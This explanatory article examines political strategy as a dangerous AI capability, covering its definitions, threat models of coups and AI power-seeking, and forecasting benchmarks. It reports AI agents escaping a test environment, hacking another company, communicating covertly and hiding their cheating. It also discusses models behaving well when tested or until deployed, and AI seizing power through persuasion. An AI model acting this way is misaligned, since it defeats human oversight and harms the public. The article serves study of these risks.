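# Political strategy as a dangerous capability of AI systems: how it could bring power and how it is tested

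## What political strategy means as a dangerous capability

AI safety researchers use "political strategy" to mean the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence where many parties are involved. Social modelling means working out what other people want and believe, and what they are likely to do next. Politicians, lobbyists and diplomats do this for a living. The concern is that an AI model (a trained system of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude) might become good enough at political strategy to give whoever runs it a great deal of power, or to gain power for ends that nobody chose.

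The standard definition of political strategy as a dangerous capability comes from a table in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities and urges developers to test for them while training a model and before releasing it. Its twenty-one authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, so the list had backing inside the companies that would have to run the tests. The paper defines "extreme" roughly as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or social and political disruption on the scale of a war between states or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments.

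The table lists political strategy alongside cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself and paying for their upkeep). Under the two-sentence entry for political strategy, a model has the capability if it can do the modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence, "not just on a micro-level but in scenarios with multiple actors" and rich social context. The suggested example is a high score in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations, where entrants assign probabilities to future events and earn points for accuracy.

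In the definition, the "actor" who gains influence could be a party, a government, a company, or the model itself. The definition also requires the model to handle situations with multiple actors, so persuading a single official is not enough, however skilfully the model does it. The example of forecasting tournaments is an imperfect fit, since a forecaster can win one without influencing anybody.

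### Bostrom's two superpowers

The idea predates the table. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which skills would matter most to an AI that set out to take control of the world, and named six "cognitive superpowers". Two of them, strategizing and social manipulation, concern politics. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI would use strategizing to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. It would use social manipulation to win support, steer people towards the actions it wants and escape human control. The other four are intelligence amplification, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

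Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. Shevlane and colleagues dropped that condition, so researchers can test whether an existing model has some political skill, and how much, without waiting for one that surpasses everyone else combined. However, a positive result means much less than it would under Bostrom's definition.

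*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) falls between the two. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which grant significant power in today's world. Its examples include "business/military/political strategy" and, separately, persuasion and manipulation. Carlsmith's argument also requires that the system make and carry out plans, and that it have what he calls strategic awareness, a reasonably accurate understanding of what gaining and keeping power over people would bring about.

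Critics have questioned from the start whether skill leads to power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of Bostrom's book the reading group quotes, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He pointed out that our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without such a gain in power. His objection is weaker against a narrow claim about political skill than against a broad one about intelligence, but it still partly applies, because a brilliant strategist with no money, office or allies may get nowhere.

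### Persuasion, deception and strategy

Three entries in the 2023 table are easy to confuse: deception, persuasion and manipulation, and political strategy. Deception, as Shevlane and colleagues describe it, covers making believable false statements, predicting how a lie will affect the person who hears it, and keeping track of what to withhold so that the false belief lasts. Persuasion and manipulation cover shaping people's beliefs, in conversation or through media such as social media posts, and getting people to do what they otherwise would not. Persuasion can reach a large audience, but it works by changing what each listener believes or does. Political strategy is choosing whom to influence, in what order and with what offer, and whom to leave alone.

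A small example shows how strategy differs from persuasion. A residents' group wants its town council to turn a car park into a public square. The council has nine members, so the motion needs five votes. Three councillors support it, four oppose it and two are undecided, so the group must win over both. Suppose its best speaker can persuade either of them half the time. If she approaches them separately, before either knows the other's answer, she gets both votes one time in four. Now suppose one of them is a newcomer who follows the other, a long-serving colleague, nine times in ten once that colleague has come out in favour. If the group talks to the long-serving councillor first and lets the newcomer hear the result, the chance of getting both votes rises to 45 per cent (0.5 × 0.9), even though the speaker is no more persuasive than before.

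The negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius call this kind of reasoning "backward mapping". *Have you chosen the right counterpart?*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes the steps: list everyone who might become involved and their interests, estimate what it would take to win each of them over and what their support would bring, find out who listens to whom and who owes whom, and then work back from the person whose agreement matters most to the agreements that must come first. Approaching the wrong person can also do harm. Some people are hard to persuade, and if an AI has a hidden aim, each attempt to persuade them may reveal part of its plan, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

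Political scientists make a similar distinction. William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of arranging the choices that other people face so that one's own side wins. Riker (1991) contrasts it with rhetoric, which is persuasion, whereas in heresthetic conviction is "at best secondary or not involved at all". The council's opponents could use it too, by moving to delay the square for a year while a consultant studies the traffic. The motion would not change anyone's opinion of the square, but a nervous councillor who would not have voted against it could now vote for delay. Drew, Endo and Noguchi apply Riker's idea to campaigns to merge local governments, and conclude that timing and control over which issues are considered can make the contest over evidence marginal and weaken some appeals to local identity.

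### Five parts of the skill

Researchers can split political strategy into five parts and test each separately: predicting actors and events, bargaining and forming coalitions, persuading, carrying out a long plan, and adapting when others respond. A single exercise that tested all five could not also show what went wrong when a model failed. The car park example applies to all five parts.

The group first has to predict how each councillor would vote today, who would follow whom, and whether an outside event, such as a budget shortfall in the spring, will change their views. It should state these predictions as probabilities that somebody can check afterwards. Otherwise it may count a polite nod as a certain vote and stop canvassing too early.

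Bargaining starts from what people want. The veteran worries about losing parking fees, so the group offers to keep half the spaces until a new car park opens by the station. One of the four opponents has no strong view of the square but badly wants a crossing outside a school in her ward. A supporter who controls part of the roads budget could back the crossing in return for her vote. That trade would bring the motion to four votes, so it would need only one of the two undecided votes. A coalition-builder also has to anticipate that the trade could lose a vote if another supporter wanted the same money for something else.

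Persuasion is the part of political strategy most like what chatbots already do routinely. Someone has to explain the scheme to the veteran in terms of fees and visitor numbers, and to the newcomer in terms of how it would benefit families in his ward, and both explanations can be true.

The group needs a long plan to coordinate the rest. The traffic count has to be ready before the finance committee meets, the motion has to go in before the deadline, and the vote should come before the summer recess. Over four months, the group must also remember what it has promised to whom, because if two councillors learn that each was promised the final say on the design, both will withdraw their support.

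When the opponents propose their traffic study, the original plan is out of date. Even if that plan was excellent in March, the group will lose if it follows it to the letter in June. The group can instead fight the amendment, accept a study that lasts six weeks and reports before the recess, or find out which councillor the amendment was meant to attract and go back to him with a better offer.

Other attempts to break down strategic skill produce similar lists. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay on which AI abilities would put humanity at risk, lists modelling individuals and groups, social skills that include persuasion and coalition-building, and robust planning over years with adjustment as things change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe "strategic competence" as anticipating how others will respond, allocating resources,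 revising plans and adapting after failure. This agreement gives the five-part division some support, but the division is still made for convenience. Two of the parts, persuasion and long-horizon planning, have their own rows in the 2023 table. Riker's agenda-setting does not fit within a single part, because it takes prediction to see how the votes would fall under each wording and planning to get the right wording to the floor.

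A model that does well on tests of all five skills may still be a poor strategist. It might forecast well and bargain well in a set exercise, yet fail to use its own forecast when it decides what to offer. It is just as easy to underestimate a model that lacks one of the skills, because a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply it, as Shevlane and colleagues point out. For example, a model that plans very well but writes wooden speeches could work with a person who speaks well.

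### How testers think about a capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would enable severe harm. This is separate from the model's propensity, which is how likely it is to use the capability harmfully, on request or unprompted. If a model can plan a campaign of forged letters from imaginary residents but refuses every time somebody asks, its capability is high but its propensity, as far as anyone has seen, is low.

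Shevlane and colleagues want developers to measure both capability and propensity, but say they should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. This caution is reasonable because propensity is harder to establish. Good conduct in an artificial exercise is weak evidence of how a model would behave given a real opportunity to gain influence, and a model that can tell it is being tested could behave well for that reason alone.

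Whether a capability matters also depends on what people could do without it. Uplift is how much better an actor does with the model than with the means they already had. If the residents' group has an organiser with twenty years' experience of council votes, a competent model may add nothing. The same model might give a group of newcomers a reasonable chance where they had almost none. A claim about uplift therefore has to specify the actor and the alternative. It belongs in a threat model, which describes a route to harm by setting out who acts, what they want, what stands in their way and what the AI changes.

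A model may score poorly on a test even though it has the capability being tested. One reason is weak elicitation, which means the tester made too little effort, through prompting, tools or training, to bring out the best the model can do. Shevlane and colleagues recall that OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its performance significantly. Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that declines to draft a political plan gets the same score as one that can't. Developers therefore sometimes test a "helpful-only" version, in which they have reduced the training to refuse harmful requests. Testing this version measures raw capability but gives little evidence of how the released product will behave.

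Most tests of political strategy are also proxy tests, which measure something easier and treat the result as a sign of political skill. The forecasting example in the 2023 definition is one. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks AI progress on the capabilities in the table, has a *Political strategy* page that relies on ForecastBench, a regularly updated test of predictions about real events. TakeoverBench says that ForecastBench does not directly measure political strategy but is the most suitable option available. It also mentions tests based on games, but questions how closely they correspond to real political decisions.

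A forecasting score is probably better at ruling out skill in political strategy than at confirming it. A model with no idea how governments or parties will react has little basis for planning, but one that could predict every vote on the council might still be unable to change any of them. Even a low score doesn't fully rule the skill out, since plenty of effective local politicians know the nine people on their council extremely well but would do badly on questions about foreign elections.

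### A skill with many honest uses

Everything the residents' group did was legitimate, and much of public life depends on the same abilities. A mediator has to know what each side could accept and which concession to ask for first. A campaigner for a new hospital needs a coalition and a schedule. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers* describes how the United States, when building a coalition that needed Arab members, began its negotiations elsewhere and kept Israel formally outside the coalition because open Israeli membership might have kept many Arab states from joining. The same page recommends careful sequencing to people who want the right guests at a charity event. Economists also study sequencing outside politics. Muenster and Reisinger (2026) examine whether entrepreneurs raising money and suppliers should approach the harder or the easier party first.

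This makes political strategy fit awkwardly on the 2023 list. Shevlane and colleagues left out generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet, even where those might help someone do harm, and political strategy is a borderline case. Few people have an honest need for help assembling a bioweapon, but many could use help chairing a difficult meeting or settling a strike. A developer who tried to remove the skill would make the model a worse adviser. Harmful use often differs from honest use in its goals, or in whether it depends on lies, threats or concealment, and capability tests don't measure either.

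The testing materials are dual-use too. Shevlane and colleagues warn that other actors could train their own models on evaluators' datasets and reuse their methods for eliciting the capability. For example, a demanding set of coalition-building exercises could be used to test a model's skill at building coalitions or to train a model to do it better.

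## How political skill could become power, and for whom

The sociologist Max Weber understood power as the ability to get one's way even when others resist. By that standard, a clever plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out, but very useful to someone who already runs a ministry. An assessor therefore needs a threat model to judge whether an AI model would let anyone do serious harm that they couldn't have done before, because a high score on a test of political strategy doesn't show this.

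### The questions in a threat model

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published a guide to writing one in August 2026, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. An assessor who follows it has to establish six things:

1. the harmful outcome, and the threshold for saying that it has happened;
2. the actor, and what that actor already has;
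3. the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens;
4. how far this changes the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the harm, or the expertise it takes;
5. the human interventions and physical constraints that remain;
6. whether the same capability also strengthens the defence.

CSIS compares the threshold to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder for reaching it. The rungs include money, staff, official authority and a distribution network, and AI can add some of the missing ones. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is for that actor to reach, not how bad it would be. A skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so the same model can matter a great deal to one actor and hardly at all to another.

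The guide works through cyberattacks, biology, and nuclear and military systems, but mentions politics only in passing. Two of the questions are harder to answer for politics. The first is what counts as harm, because political influence comes in degrees, unlike the release of a pathogen, and a group that wins an election with a better strategy has harmed nobody. An assessor has to name either an outcome that would be harmful however it came about, such as a president whom no court or election can remove, or a means that makes the outcome harmful, such as a campaign run through invented supporters. The second is who would defend against the threat. A hospital's computer network has a security team, but the people who would have to stop a political strategist are rival parties, journalists, judges and voters, many of whom could be using the same model for their own ends.

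### An outside group that wants to sway a public

Suppose a group that has some money but holds no political office wants to win a national referendum through a covert campaign. Two million people will vote, and polls put the group's side behind by 48 to 52 per cent, or 80,000 votes. Each voter who changes sides closes the gap by two votes, so the group needs just over 40,000 to switch. If it reaches 200,000 opposing voters and its messages change one vote in fifty, it gains 4,000 voters. An AI model that doubled the messages' persuasive effect would raise that to 8,000. With the same reach, the group would have to convert just over one in five of the people it reaches to win. Greater reach alone would not be enough, because at one in fifty the group would need to reach over two million opposing voters, and there are only 1.04 million.

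The figures are invented, but any campaign's effect depends on the number of people it reaches multiplied by the share who change their minds. Doubling a campaign's persuasiveness has no more effect than doubling its audience, and an obscure group usually lacks the audience. CSIS likewise argues that AI can already produce propaganda at scale, but that meaningful political influence remains difficult because it also takes an audience and a presence on the platforms where people read.

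A political strategist would try to win votes in blocks instead of one at a time, since many members of a trade union, a church or a small party follow its recommendation. A model that was good at social modelling could work out which of these organisations were still undecided and what their leaders cared about. It could also do the drafting, translation and scheduling that a group would otherwise have to hire people to do. But secrecy, which protects a covert campaign, also makes it harder to build a coalition. A union's leaders will want to know who is asking for their support, and a hidden group can't easily make them promises because nobody can hold it to them.

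Money buys part of an audience, though opponents can spend too. AI companies and their executives backed different candidates in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the race, according to a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda, which the Bulgarian site Investor.bg reported under the title *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата* ("AI companies are fighting for the power of governments"). Since the donors supported rivals, some of the spending must have cancelled out. Strategic advantages would cancel out in much the same way if every campaign had a model of similar quality.

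Voters could also use AI to defend themselves. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes citizens using AI agents to check whether the evidence supports a politician's claims and whether the politician used to say something different. Today such checks take time and expertise that few voters have. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) considers a more extreme case, in which AI-written propaganda can persuade people of virtually anything, so they need another AI to filter what reaches them. The public would then depend heavily on whoever ran the filter.

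An outside group probably has the most to gain from a capable model, relative to what it had before, but is also the furthest from power. Even if it wins a vote, it still holds no office and must rely on officials who disliked the result to carry it out.

### A leader or company insider with AI that others lack

Someone inside a government or an AI company starts with much more power than an outsider. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to seize power. One concern is exclusive access, where a leader or a few insiders can use a far more capable system than anyone else has. Another is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its ordinary users or the state but in fact serves the person who arranged this.

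AI could weaken an old constraint on political power, which is the need for other people's cooperation. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs clerks, police officers and soldiers to go along with it, and any of them may refuse, resign or call a journalist. According to *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, automation could reduce the value of human labour and let small groups direct very large AI workforces. If AI systems did most of the state's work, far fewer people would be able to refuse.

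Political skill would help a plotter deal with the people who are still needed. For example, ten agency heads might all object to an unlawful order, but each will refuse it only if he expects at least four of the others to refuse. All ten will refuse if they have talked to each other, but all ten will comply if each believes he is alone. A plotter who could predict what each official believes about the others would have a large advantage. The officials could remove much of that advantage, without using AI, by telling each other what they think of the order.

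The plotter's other needs depend on his position. A head of government already has an office, legal authority and command of armed force, and may lack only a pretext and reliable helpers. A company insider has the model, money and technical control over systems that others use, but he has no police, courts or claim to rule that citizens would recognise. Political skill could help him find an ally who has those things, but it is a poor substitute for them.

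Companies are also much smaller than states. 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP. No AI company has a large technical lead, either. In June 2026 Cotra observed that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were within a few months of each other in capability. She is more worried about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow extremely fast, because a lead of a few months could then become a large advantage.

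The British East India Company became a sovereign power. As Mukunda recounts, it minted coins, ran courts, collected Bengal's taxes from 1765 and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its shares or took payments from it. Britain nationalised the company after the Indian uprising of 1857 and took over its lands and army, but by then the company had plundered and ruled much of India for more than a century. Its friends in Parliament helped it, but it also had revenue and soldiers, and no AI company has a comparable army.

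Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS he worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He said he preferred some form of oversight by several democratically elected governments. Obsolete, a newsletter hostile to him, quotes the interview in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* and objects that the public has never been asked, through any legitimate process, whether anyone should build such systems at all.

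Relying on AI would also be risky for the plotter. A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the system were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend, the plotter would have made it much easier for the system to take power for itself.

### An AI system that pursues its own ends through people

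Bostrom imagined an AI using social manipulation to win support and escape control. Carlsmith sets out the case for worrying about this kind of system as six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand what power over people would bring them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
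3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

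Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises rest on the claim that power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner would by default have a reason to seek it, even if nobody had built it to be ambitious.

Political skill comes into the argument in two places, one of which is the second premise. Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine extremely clever chimpanzees who could design vaccines or win a senate race for whoever employed them. People who refused their help would lose to people who accepted it, so the chimpanzees would gain real influence without having to escape. An AI system with good political judgement could likewise end up advising ministers because its advice was good. If it had long-term goals of its own, it would also have a reason to behave well until it was deployed, since deployment would give it more influence.

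The other place is the fifth premise, where the system has to succeed against opposition. The means Carlsmith lists include paying people, making them promises, persuading them and threatening them, as well as broader kinds of social influence, such as lobbying, shaping political debate, weakening institutions, and backing particular candidates, companies or dictators. Much of this could be peaceful, and the system might gain much of its power by selling services that people want. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) also counts politics and persuasion among the advantages that AI systems could have over humanity, along with hacking, drones and robots, and new weapons. Paul Christiano headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, and the text introduces three public lectures he gave that November.

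The system would start without a body, a vote, legal standing or an office. Until machines can do most physical work, it would depend on people, who talk to each other and change their minds. Carlsmith warns that going from seeking power to getting and keeping it, especially on a large scale, "is non-trivial". A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best human organisations, particularly if they have trustworthy AI of their own. A serious AI incident could also bring recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as high-profile nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Carlsmith is less confident about patient systems. A system that expects people to catch it may behave well for years after deployment, until circumstances change enough to make the risk worthwhile.

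An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about the early steps. OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them cheat. Christiano and Wiblin think the episode followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that the main things missing were the ambition to take over fully and a view of humans as obstacles. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that the agents broke instructions, communicated covertly and covered up their cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Either way, the agents were attacking computers, so the incident bears on secrecy and coordination between AI systems but gives almost no evidence about whether they could win over a minister or a party.

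People could also lose influence to AI without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies have served human interests because they needed people to take part in them. In their account, companies replace staff with AI to stay competitive. They grow richer and use the money to influence policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to keep its citizens content. None of this requires anyone to plot to gain power, so a dangerous-capability evaluation that found no political skill in any model would not rule it out.

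### What the probability estimates rest on

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post from November, gives the most detailed recent estimate for the human routes. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who saw an even chance of both conditions holding would put the chance that they hold and power becomes this concentrated at 11.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.23), and would need a separate estimate for worlds in which either condition fails.

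The author says that the ranges are wide and that the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model, which takes finer-grained gut estimates as inputs. Such a model can keep guesses consistent with each other, but it adds no new evidence.

The breakdown by route is more useful to an assessor than the total. In nonplus's estimate, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the home government could notice the company's growing power and step in. Readers can assess that reason even if they doubt the 8 per cent figure.

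Estimates of the chance of AI takeover rest on different assumptions. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe through his six premises at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. His argument assumes AI systems that do not do what people intend, whereas the 23 per cent assumes systems that do, so the two figures cannot simply be added. Christiano's figure is far higher, at roughly 50 per cent, but it applies if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes they won't. He also gave a shorter-term estimate to Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) reports it as a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development down.

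Breakthrough Journal objects to this style of argument and asks people to examine the pathways and assumptions behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophe. Christiano concedes much of this, saying in the lectures that there is no quantitative model or comparable class of past events to draw on, and that any number expresses somebody's subjective opinion. Assessors of political strategy face a further limitation, because none of the estimates separates political skill from hacking, weapons, money and technical progress. A reader therefore can't tell how much lower the 23 per cent would be if every model were very bad at politics.

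### Does intelligence bring power?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that intelligence is not power, which is the main objection to all three threat models. Carlsmith partly agrees. He says that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, in reply to writers who argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He adds that a lone human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Most of the power that seems to come from human intelligence belongs to groups with technology and institutions that took centuries to build.

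In biology, AI's help with written plans has not carried over into laboratory results. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial with 153 people in a real laboratory, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the work. Good political plans can also fail to win votes in the legislature, and opponents actively work to defeat them.

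The careers of human politicians could only partly settle whether political skill would bring an AI system power. If abler people win office more often, that shows ability helps people who can stand for election, have a party behind them and know the district. The same ability might not help a system with none of these advantages. The gap in ability between two human candidates is also small compared with the gap Bostrom and Carlsmith have in mind, so evidence from elections could underestimate the effect of a much larger advantage.

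One reply to the objection is that many copies of a model can work at once. Good political strategists are scarce. A party fighting 500 seats may have a dozen of them, whereas a capable model could work on every seat and remember what it had learned in each. According to 80,000 Hours, many people believe that leading AI projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within the next decade. Carlsmith adds that copies may share information and coordinate much better than groups of people do. This partly answers the point about groups, because a large number of copies would itself be a kind of organisation. But extra copies don't increase what people have to give, so the residents in the car park example would still need five councillors' votes however many strategists they had.

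Speed is another advantage with limits. A system that can read a long bill in seconds and draft amendments before the other parties have met could win many small contests, and it might do even better in a crisis, when officials have only hours to decide. But elections are held on fixed dates, courts take months, and a system can build a reputation for keeping promises only as those promises come due. Speed probably matters most when it lets one side finish before the other notices, which is one reason Carlsmith puts so much weight on whether a system can hide what it is doing.

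Both advantages also depend on what the opponents have. Carlsmith stresses that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's own capability. The leading companies are only months apart, so a campaign that uses a thousand AI strategists should expect its opponents to have about as many of similar quality. An actor with exclusive access to such a system would not face equally equipped opponents.

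The most persuasive reply is that the objection is correct, but some people already have power. A minister or president can supply the authority, staff, audience and legal standing that a model lacks, while the model supplies judgement, patience and labour, so neither has to gain power alone. This fits nonplus's view that most of the risk involves a head of government, but that view is a judgement, not independent evidence for the reply.

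A president already has experienced advisers, so a model that gives equally good political advice adds little skill. It might still matter a great deal by replacing advisers who would have objected, leaked the plan or resigned, but a test of political strategy would not detect that. A trial that gives the model to a novice is also a poor guide, since the novice's score may rise a lot without bringing him any closer to power. An assessor concerned with this route to power would compare experienced officials working with the model against the same officials working with their usual staff, and would separately ask which of those staff the model could replace.

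## Testing how well models predict political events and actors

An experiment with serving officials would be slow, and few would volunteer. Forecasting is much easier to test, since the tester only has to ask a model for probabilities, wait, and check what happened. The 2023 definition of political strategy gives forecasting competitions as its example. TakeoverBench found few alternatives and describes forecasting as "a fundamental component of strategic planning".

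Clients already pay for political forecasts. Toby Shevlane, the first author of the 2023 paper, later cofounded Mantic, which sells AI forecasts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has also worked for the British government.

### How the Brier score works

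ForecastBench, the test that TakeoverBench uses, grades forecasts with the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a bill has a true chance of 0.7 of passing. Someone who reports 0.7 scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who exaggerates to 0.8 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22, which is worse. If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest only when p = q.

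The second term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and it varies between questions. A perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.25 on an evenly balanced vote but under 0.05 on a bill with a 95 per cent chance of passing, so raw scores on different questions are a poor way to compare forecasters. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the results on an index where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

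### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute created ForecastBench and updates it continually. All its questions are about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Some are "market" questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet or post probabilities. The others are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, and FRED, a database of economic statistics. Entrants to the main leaderboard may search the web, combine several models or train a model for the task.

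The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters predicting events 60 days ahead.

Models have closed most or all of the gap with superforecasters. In an earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

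The July 2026 standings, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, came slightly ahead of that projection. A system from Cassi AI led the AI entries. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. These results are compatible with equality but don't establish it, since a slightly weaker system could easily produce them too.

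Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. In April, superforecasters still led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). A lead on market questions matters more for politics than a lead on dataset questions because market questions more often concern one-off events. On dataset questions, a model can do well by looking up how often something has happened in the past.

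Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute is comparing steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The institute concedes that it last polled superforecasters that year, and that its statistical method for comparing their forecasts with those of newer systems grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. The data support at most a claim of "likely parity" until people and current systems answer the same questions.

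Market questions are also a weak test because ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard on 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating it. An entrant that always copied the price would therefore have outscored most forecasters without knowing anything about politics.

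TakeoverBench's table, as it stood in April 2026, shows how much a model's score can depend on receiving the crowd's forecast. The scale runs from 0 per cent for the worst forecaster in the dataset to 100 per cent for the best. OpenAI's o3 scored 20 per cent with the crowd's forecast and 8 per cent without it. GPT-5 had the top score, 23 per cent, also with the crowd's forecast. The best score without it was 12 per cent, by a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newest model in the table dates from August 2025, so the 23 per cent doesn't reflect what later models can do.

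### Contests between AI systems and people

Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a public forecasting platform, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The cup's hundreds of entrants answered questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

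The low cost of AI forecasts matters most to small groups that have no analysts of their own. A panel of superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company offers a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars.

The cup is weaker evidence about who forecasts best, because its human entrants weren't necessarily the strongest in the world and it covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

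Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison. In spring 2026 it put the same 99 questions to ten of its professional forecasters and to the ten bots that scored best on a separate set of questions. It hid the professionals' answers from the bots and combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

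| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual professionals may still outperform the bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring and four did in the summer, although luck affects individual rankings more than team scores.

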